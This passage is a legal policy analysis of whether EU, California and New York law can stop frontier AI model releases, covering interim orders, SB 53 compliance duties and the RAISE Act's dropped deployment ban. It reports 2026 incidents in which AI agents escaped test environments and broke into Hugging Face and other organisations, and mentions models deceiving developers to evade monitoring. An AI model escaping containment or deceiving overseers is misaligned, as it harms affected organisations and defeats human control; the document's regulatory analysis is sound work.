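- urgency, due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
- a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the Act appears, on a first look at the evidence, to have been broken.

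The regulation sets no time limit for such an order. The clause is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency stop for a frontier model, and the Future of Life Institute strongly supported it.

The clause's legal basis could be challenged. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A developer could argue that a power to block a product is neither of these, and that only the legislators could create it. The Commission could answer that the clause only sets out how to use a power it already has under Article 93. That answer is weaker for unreleased models, where the clause would add most to the Commission's powers. Article 101 also doesn't separately list breach of an interim order as a ground for fines, so the Commission might have to make a parallel request under Article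 93 before it could fine a company for ignoring one.

Some duties under the AI Act clearly apply before release, so a provider could infringe the Act with an unreleased model. For example, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), also limits the research exclusion to models used "for the sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A company that has set a launch date and signed up customers is doing more than research.

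The Commission can therefore probably stop an imminent launch if the developer has plainly skipped its risk assessment, or if the assessment shows an intolerable danger. It has a much weaker case for interrupting a training run or internal research tests.

### What the AI Office did in 2026

The question of whether the Act applies to testing arose almost immediately. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*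 (2026) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

The Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues, so it mostly concerned copyright.

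In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall providers' most advanced models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). He also said it was high time for providers to get those models under control.

All the companies answered the August questions about safety. On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Virkkunen as wanting to know how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that information requests always come first, but that investigations are also possible.

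EU investigative proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI may be close. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that both companies were expected to face them. Even if proceedings open, the Commission would be some way from ordering a withdrawal or imposing a fine.

### Whether the Commission could go through with it

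Sceptics doubt that the AI Office has enough staff. Christoph calls it significantly under-resourced and says that even fewer outsiders are qualified to evaluate frontier models. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen gave this worry some support when she told ECO that over the summer the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

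According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Virkkunen said that the EU has enough tools to deal with systems that escape control, that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and that a scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, which should help with evaluations. But 60 advisers can't replace full-time staff who can examine several companies' models at once.

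Political pressure may matter as much. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google about $1 billion in July 2026 under its competition rules for digital markets. The article also noted that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. The Commission had no power to demand access then, so the delay is better evidence of how the old arrangement worked than of how the new one will.

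The best comparison is probably the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly. By December 2026, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counted 20 preliminary findings of a breach since 2023 but fines against only three companies: AliExpress, Temu and X. Critics call the Commission hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake.

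The Commission has pursued American companies, including X, which is one of the three. On 3 December it accused Meta of doing too little about scams (*Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook*, 2026). It had opened that case in April 2024, about two years and eight months earlier, and a frontier model could be obsolete after that long.

That record is a greater concern for fines than for withdrawals, because the Commission can request a withdrawal without first opening proceedings for a fine. The tariff threat is a stronger objection. The Google fine shows that the Commission will fine an American company despite some political consequences, but it has never tried to remove a leading American AI model from the European market. It would most likely seek a negotiated restriction first, which it could easily accept through the commitments procedure.

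### The test case after release

Suppose the developer has released its model in the EU despite the 8% failure rate of its safeguards. If the developer signed the Code, the AI Office will find its test results on biological risk in its Model Report. Otherwise, the office can request them under Article 91.

The AI Office would probably open a structured dialogue. The developer might offer to limit the model to vetted customers until the failure rate falls below an agreed figure, and the Commission could make that offer binding. If the developer offered nothing useful, the AI Office could evaluate the model, and a result close to 8% would be good grounds for serious and substantiated concern. The Commission could then request better safeguards. It could instead skip the evaluation and request a withdrawal at once, relying on the developer's own tests. The developer hosts the model itself, so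 it could comply within hours.

The developer would again point to its rival's model. That model is relevant to whether a withdrawal is appropriate, and the argument would be stronger if the Commission had left the rival alone for no good reason. But the Commission can send the rival the same request, and an attacker has more chances with two models available than with one. If the developer still refused, it could be fined up to $60 million, and its customers could keep using its model while the Commission prepared the case.

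## California's SB 53: disclosure, and a duty to keep published promises

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Critical harms included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, as Gluck explains in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has no such ban but requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, which can include a promise not to release a model.

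### What SB 53 dropped from SB 1047

SB 1047 would also have required developers to implement "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model, as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. A developer could have met that requirement without ever shutting a model down, so the obligation to hold a model back would have come from the ban on release.

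In his veto message, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also worried that the bill could harm innovation. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set stringent standards by model size without adequately considering whether the systems were used in high-risk environments.

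Most of this is about which models SB 1047 covered, and it applies to SB 53 as well, because SB 53 also selects models by the computation used to train them and ignores where customers use them. In its findings, the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need more legislation. The two bills differ more in what they demand of developers. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* lists deployment prohibitions, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board among the provisions lost with SB 1047. SB 53 kept the written safety plan, the incident reports and the protection for whistleblowers.

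### The case for disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened experts in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. It calls the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047, with "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

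*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, traces the reasoning behind SB 53 to the working group. AI changes so fast that a government that regulates early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because the companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check their claims.

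This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into a statute. It is less persuasive against a ban like SB 1047's, which set a general standard of unreasonable risk and did not depend on any particular test. A legislature can forbid unreasonable risk without knowing which tests will be best in three years, although a court would still need evidence about what the tests available at the time can measure.

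Oversight is also weak in practice. SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a model and, as Stanford Law School points out, requires no independent audit. Officials depend mainly on the companies' own summaries, whistleblowers and the attorney general's subpoenas. The duty to comply with the framework is the one part of SB 53 that can oblige a company to hold a model back, and Stanford Law School overlooks it when it concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

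### What each duty can do to a release

The duties below come from California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

In its safety framework, a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and security for unreleased weights. One of the ten is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The developer must therefore describe a review, but the statute doesn't require it to say that a bad result will stop the release.

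The statute sets a minimum for a framework's contents by defining it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If a company published only a statement of good intentions, with no protocols, the attorney general could argue that it had failed to publish a compliant framework, which is punishable. But the statute doesn't specify how far the protocols must reduce risk, so a framework delays or prevents a release only if the developer has written it to do so.

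Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report covers basics such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps they took to follow their framework. A developer can include this information in the system card it would probably publish anyway.

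This duty is procedural and easy to meet. A developer that has tested its model must write up the results before deploying it, but the results do not have to be good. A company could report that its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and release it the same day without breaching this duty. The public would know about the danger unless the company redacted that detail. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the company must describe what it removed and why, to the extent those concerns permit.

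SB 53 requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use of their models, normally every quarter. These summaries can't delay a release, because their schedule isn't tied to a launch and the Office has no power under SB 53 to object. They may still matter, since a summary could alert the state before the model is released. But the duty covers only "any assessment" the developer has made, so a developer that made few assessments would not have much to send.

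Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stolen weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The only other incidents that count are harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company without hurting anyone, its developer could well dispute that it had to report this. The law does not require a developer to suspend a model after reporting an incident, or forbid it to release the model afterwards.

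**Whistleblower protection.** SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and normally have to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee can't stop a release this way, but of SB 53's duties, these are the most likely to bring a broken promise to the attorney general's attention before launch, when a court order would do the most good.

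Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This rule doesn't prevent a release either, but it makes it risky to release a model in breach of the framework and claim to have complied.

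### How a promise becomes a duty to halt

SB 53's section on penalties lists a company's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation, so a company that promises there not to release a model has a legal duty to halt. Without SB 53, a company that broke such a promise would face mainly embarrassment, or perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers.

The attorney general only has to show that the company set a condition and released the model before meeting it, not that the model is dangerous. That should be much easier to prove than an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which under SB 1047 would have required expert evidence about what the model might do. A specific promise can also cover more than SB 53's definition of deployment. The framework has to address extensive internal use, so a developer that promises to keep a model from its own staff until the safeguards work must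 keep that promise too.

This approach is weak because the developer chooses what to promise. A company with a precise stopping rule takes on a legal risk that a competitor with vague language avoids, so SB 53 gives every developer's lawyers a reason to prefer "we will consider" to "we will not". Public pressure and rules elsewhere counter this incentive. If a signatory to the EU Code also published its European framework in California, SB 53 would require it to follow that framework's criteria for acceptable risk. The signatory could avoid this by keeping separate documents for the EU and California.

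The developer can also change the promise without anyone's approval. It has 30 days to publish a change, so it is unclear whether a company could rewrite its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new version four weeks later. The company would argue that the new version took effect on adoption and that the statute expressly allows 30 days to publish it. The attorney general would answer that the statute requires a developer to publish and comply with the same framework, so the published version is the binding one. Leaving the old version online while ignoring it might also be misleading. The attorney general has the better argument, because otherwise the duty to comply would mean very little on the day of release. A cautious developer would avoid the dispute by publishing the new version before releasing the model.

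If the developer breaks its promise, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which rises with the severity of the violation, up to the $1 million cap. The statute doesn't define how violations are counted, so it is unclear whether a single release in breach of the framework counts as one violation or as one for each day or each customer.

SB 53's section on penalties applies only to large frontier developers, so the state would have to use some other law against a smaller one that ignored its duties under the act.

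### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect and concerned a developer's duty to comply with its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the allegation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

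OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal safety experts agreed. But it also called the framework's wording ambiguous, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

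The critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that a California Legislature digest lists among SB 53's sponsors, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out the autonomy in question, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

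The complaint alleges that the safeguards were a condition of release. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI had to add them first or hold the model back, a duty to halt that came entirely from OpenAI's own document. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the safety report it published with the model. That reading either clarified the existing promise or materially modified it. A modification would mean that OpenAI relaxed its promise at the moment of release, which SB 53 may well permit as long as the company published the new text and a justification in time. Either way, the duty depends on the developer's wording, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. A court could read unclear wording against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts, but none has done so yet.

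The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced any action on the complaint, so the allegation remains untested.

### Whether a court could stop a release

SB 53 itself does not give courts this power over models. Its chapter on frontier developers provides only for civil penalties. Its chapter on whistleblowers lets courts issue injunctions, but these protect employees and don't keep a model off the market. A developer would argue that the legislature knew how to authorise injunctions and chose not to do so for frameworks.

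But the California Legislature also wrote that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The existing Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and courts can issue injunctions against them, even before a company begins them. California courts have long treated a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice under this law. The attorney general could therefore argue that a developer violates SB 53 by selling a model in breach of its own framework, and ask a judge to stop the sales. The clause that reserves SB 53's penalties to the attorney general doesn't obviously prevent this, because it concerns penalties and the attorney general would be the one suing.

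This route is probably available, though nobody appears to have used it to stop a model's release. A judge would have to weigh the danger to the public against the harm to the company and its customers, and would want evidence quickly. An order limited to the promised safeguards would be easier to justify than an indefinite ban, since it would only hold the company to what it had published.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is already using the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, in a case about testing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department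 of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta could still rely on a breach of SB 53 as one of the unlawful practices.

The allegations are close to the problems SB 53 is meant to address. According to the complaint, OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If the claim about the subpoenas is accurate, it is a serious problem for "trust but verify", because a state needs to know what happened in a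 company's tests to check whether the company kept its promises.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself had called the attack a "warning shot".

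The suit challenges how OpenAI develops and tests models, so an injunction might restrict work that falls outside SB 53's definition of deployment. If the court accepts that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, California will be able to interrupt dangerous work without relying on any promise by the developer. But the case is at an early stage, and the court could order better monitoring without ordering anyone to withdraw a model.

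### The audit laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors. Neither gives California a new power to stop a model, though some readers may take them for a licensing system.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary status, "independent verification organization", for auditors that show the state more expertise. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers don't need an audit to do business in California, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are mandatory. The state can remove an auditor from the registry and refer violations to the attorney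 general, but it can't suspend a model because of poor audit results.

AB 1405 and SB 813 could still help with enforcement. An audit report under AB 1405 must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, so it could give the attorney general good evidence that a developer had broken its framework. SB 813 also makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm a model has caused, which gives companies some reason to commission one. But a company that expects an unfavourable report can choose not to commission it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was building its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

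Nine days later Newsom signed an executive order that could lead to stronger requirements. It brings forward some deadlines for the audit laws and calls for expert recommendations by 16 November on whether to place verifiers inside frontier companies, have them check safety frameworks, extend incident reporting to loss of control, and create a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. The kill switch resembles the shutdown capability in the bill he vetoed in 2024. The order only seeks advice on these measures, so it doesn't require developers to build anything, and even a mandatory switch would leave open who could use it and when.

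Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as attempts to get past another company's security. This would close a gap, because the law's current definition of a critical safety incident probably misses many of these events. As described, the change would help developers notice when they should stop but would not require them to stop.

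### The test case, with and without a promise

In the first case, the invented developer's framework promises not to deploy a model with expert-level biological capability until the safeguards fail in fewer than 1% of attempts. The safeguards fail in 8%. If the company releases the model in California anyway, it breaks SB 53, whatever its executives think of the danger. If its transparency report also claims that it followed the framework, that claim is probably a second violation. The attorney general could seek at most $2 million for the two violations together.

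An injunction would cost the company far more. An employee on the safety team might report the 8% figure before the launch to the attorney general, who could ask a court to block the release until the company met its own standard. The judge would not have to decide how many people the model might kill, because the company has already said publicly what it would do.

The developer could most easily avoid a violation by openly amending its framework before the launch. The new version could accept a failure rate of 10% and justify this by pointing out that a rival already sells a similar model. The attorney general might find that reason weak, but SB 53 sets no standard for judging it. The release would then comply with the framework, but it would leave a public record that the company had weakened its safeguards in order to release the model.

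Now suppose that the company never promised in its framework to wait, only that a senior committee would review the test results and the adequacy of the safeguards before each release. The committee notes the 8% failure rate and approves the launch, and the company publishes an accurate transparency report that summarises the biological tests. The company has then done everything that SB 53 requires and can release the model immediately. To stop the release, the attorney general would have to argue that it was an unfair business practice or a public nuisance, and prove the danger.

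## New York's RAISE Act: the deployment ban and its removal

On 12 June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047's ban in California, New York's legislature passed its own. The bill barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and the rewritten act has no such ban. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not operate a model in New York until it has filed a statement about its ownership, but no rule forbids it from releasing a model for being too dangerous.

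### What the bill demanded before a release

The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk, which tracks state legislation. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version, and send that version to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm".

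The ban went further than the duty to install safeguards. A developer might use the best safeguards available, and users might still bypass them too often. A court could find those safeguards appropriate, but the ban would still forbid deployment if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

The bill did not require an audit, although earlier drafts did. The developer only had to review its own protocol once a year and update it if necessary. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in the earlier drafts.

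### What makes a risk unreasonable

The bill didn't define "unreasonable", so a court would probably have turned to negligence law, which has long used the word. A well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is unreasonable if B is less than P x L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm.

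Suppose that better safeguards would delay a launch by a month and cost the developer $50 million, and that the attack they are meant to prevent would kill 10,000 people. If the court values each life at $10 million, the total loss would be $100 billion. Releasing the model without the safeguards is then unreasonable if they would cut the chance of the attack by more than 1 in 2,000. If the delay also deprived the public of something valuable, such as help with medical research, the court could add that to the burden, which would raise the threshold.

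Nobody can currently estimate the chance of such an attack that precisely. The state's expert might have said that the safeguards would reduce it by 1 in 500, and the developer's expert 1 in 50,000. A judge would therefore have looked for firmer evidence, such as other companies' safeguards, the developer's own protocol, and any internal warnings that it ignored. Less certain science would thus have increased the legal risk that a careful company faced from its own documents.

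The definition of critical harm also narrowed the ban where a human attacker misused a model. The harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The New York State Senate's first version of the bill required only that the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the attacker to cause the harm.

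Two of these conditions could have weakened the ban in the most dangerous cases. A developer could argue that a biological attack is never a probable consequence of a release, only a possible one. The attorney general would answer that with millions of users, some attempts at misuse are very likely, but an attempt may not lead to a mass-casualty attack. A developer could also argue that if no safeguard can prevent misuse of a model, the resulting harm was not reasonably preventable and the ban doesn't apply, which would exempt the most dangerous models. The better answer is that keeping a model from the public is itself a security measure, so the harm was preventable, but the drafters should have stated this in the bill.

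The ban also did not cover some serious misuse. Apart from weapons of mass destruction, critical harm included only crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. If a criminal gang had directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the damage would probably not have counted as critical harm.

### Whether the ban imposed strict liability

The Future of Privacy Forum was only partly right to describe the ban as strict liability, which usually means that a defendant has to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

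A developer could have violated the ban even if it sincerely believed its model was safe, because the attorney general would not have had to prove that it knew the model was too dangerous. By contrast, the bill's rule on false statements applied only to a developer that made them "knowingly", so the legislature could have included a knowledge requirement in the ban but did not.

But the word "unreasonable" requires a judgement about conduct that true strict liability does not require. If a developer released a model with a small, well-managed risk and an attacker used it to kill 200 people, the developer would not have violated the ban. A developer could also have violated the ban without anyone being hurt. The rule was closer to negligence, except that the state could act before there was a victim. New York's courts have similarly said that the test for defective product design, which also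 weighs risk against usefulness, resembles negligence despite its strict-liability label.

How strict the ban was would have depended on whether it covered dangerous capabilities that no reasonable test could have found. On a literal reading it did, because releasing a model with such a capability would "create an unreasonable risk" whatever the developer could have known. A court might well have limited the ban to risks that the developer could have discovered, because it is hard to call a decision unreasonable when nobody had the information to make a better one.

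### Who would have decided, and when

The developer would have decided first whether its model posed an unreasonable risk. Its protocol would have had to describe in detail how it tested for that risk, but the developer would not have needed anyone's approval to deploy. If the attorney general disagreed and sued, a court would have decided the question for itself.

The bill let the attorney general bring a civil action "for a violation", so a developer could have argued that the state had to wait until the model was deployed before suing. But courts can usually restrain an unlawful act that someone is about to commit, and the bill expressly allowed injunctions. The bill also counted everyday internal use as deployment, so a violation would arguably have begun once the company's accountants or sales staff were working with the model, even if no customer had access yet.

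The attorney general probably could have stopped a release, but would seldom have known that there was reason to. Before deployment, the developer had to submit its protocol but not its test results, and it could deploy immediately afterward. Incident reports would have helped more. The bill required a report within 72 hours if, for example, weights were stolen or controls failed in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The amended act adopts California's narrower definition of an incident, so officials may learn less about a model before it does damage.

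An injunction could have taken a hosted model offline after its release, but to stop a model with published weights, the state would have had to act before the launch.

### The removal, and eight days in March

In New York, a governor who dislikes part of a bill can agree on changes with the legislature and then sign the bill as passed. The legislature passes the changes in its next session as a chapter amendment. The original text stands until the amendment becomes law.

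Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that she signed the bill on the basis of her agreement with the legislature.

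The dates, from the two bills, PolicyRisk and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, run as follows:

- 12 June 2025: both chambers pass the original bill.
- 9 December 2025: the legislature delivers it to Hochul.
- 19 December 2025: she signs it.
- 6 January 2026: legislators introduce the amendment.
- 28 January 2026: the Senate passes the amendment.
- 11 March 2026: the Assembly passes it.
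- 19 March 2026: the original act takes effect, on the ninetieth day after signing.
- 20 March 2026: the legislature delivers the amendment to Hochul.
- 27 March 2026: she signs it, which moves the act's effective date to 1 January 2027.

Going by the wording of the two statutes, New York's deployment ban was in force from 19 March until Hochul signed the amendment. The clause that postponed the act to 2027 became law on 27 March, eight days after the original start date.

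Nobody appears to have enforced the ban during the eight days it was law. In theory, a violation from that period could still be penalized, because repealing a New York law does not normally cancel penalties already incurred. A developer would argue that the legislature clearly meant to postpone the whole act and had announced the deal three months earlier. A lawsuit seems very unlikely, but a lawyer who told a client that the ban was never law would be wrong.

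The sequence also explains why some published summaries do not match the law that developers must follow from January 2027. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), dated 5 January, summarised the text as signed and warned that changes were coming. Alston & Bird gave 19 March 2026 as the effective date, which was correct until 27 March. AGORA's tracker entry, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, describes the enacted law as prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks.

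### The arguments over dropping the ban

When the bill passed, its Senate sponsor, Gounardes (2025), asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. The comparison fits the duty to install safeguards better than it fits the ban, because a car maker can look up exactly what a seatbelt must do. But US law also lets regulators order recalls of defective cars, and it defines vehicle safety partly as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, so the phrase is not new to US law.

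Hochul's complaint about specificity is still the best argument against the ban. Car makers know what a safe brake is because regulators and engineers have spent decades writing detailed standards. Frontier developers in 2026 had no agreed figure for how often a safeguard may fail. A developer would have learned the limit only when a court ruled, possibly after paying a $10 million penalty.

This is a reason to make the standard more precise, but the amendment deleted the standard instead. The legislature could have listed the factors a court must weigh, protected developers that followed a recognised safety standard, or asked the new regulator to publish thresholds. Part of the old idea remains in the amended act's findings, where the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion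 to foreseeable risks, but no operative section makes this a duty.

The drafters had also worried about dangers that publishing a report can't prevent. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), their stated reasons for the bill included AI's potential use in devastating cyberattacks and the production of bioweapons. If those fears are sound, it is odd to let a developer release a model after accurately describing such a danger. California's answer is that disclosure produces the evidence for better rules later. That is reasonable for harms that build up slowly, but much less so for a single attack that kills thousands.

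Industry mostly argued for consistency. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" and clearer expectations for companies that operate in several states. This argument is sound for definitions and forms, since two incompatible tests for the same incident add costs without protecting anyone. It is weaker for the ban, because a company that withheld a model from New York would have broken no rule in California. Even after the amendment, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and has a registration system that California lacks.

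The White House objects on other grounds. In September 2026 an official said that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A New York ban could have had that effect if developers had found it easier to delay a model everywhere than to withhold it from one state. But developers already block or delay products in particular countries, so they could probably have excluded New York too.

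It is unclear who asked for the ban to be removed. The Wikipedia article on the act attributes the removal to negotiations between Hochul and the legislature. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the act, and that a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited donations) opposed Assembly sponsor Alex Bores. The New York Law Journal commentary suggests that business concerns strongly influenced the governor. The six months between the act's passage and its delivery to the governor left plenty of time for lobbying, but none of this shows that a particular company requested the removal.

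The sponsors accepted the result. Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the amendment and called the law "an enormous win" in the signing announcement, reposted in News-Photos-Features' *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*. The sponsors may have preferred a weaker law to a veto like the one SB 1047 received in California.

Hochul has since become more interested in stopping dangerous models. After several AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, she said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in the coming months she will explore ways to build on the act. She has not proposed restoring the ban.

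### The two texts compared

| | As signed on 19 December 2025 | As amended on 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Critical harm: death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Covered developers | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue; lighter duties for smaller ones |
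| Deployment ban | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None; developers must comply with their own frameworks |
| Audit | None; annual review by the developer | None; annual review by the developer |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Expressly available | Not mentioned |
| Regulator | Attorney general, with reports also going to the homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with enforcement by the attorney general |

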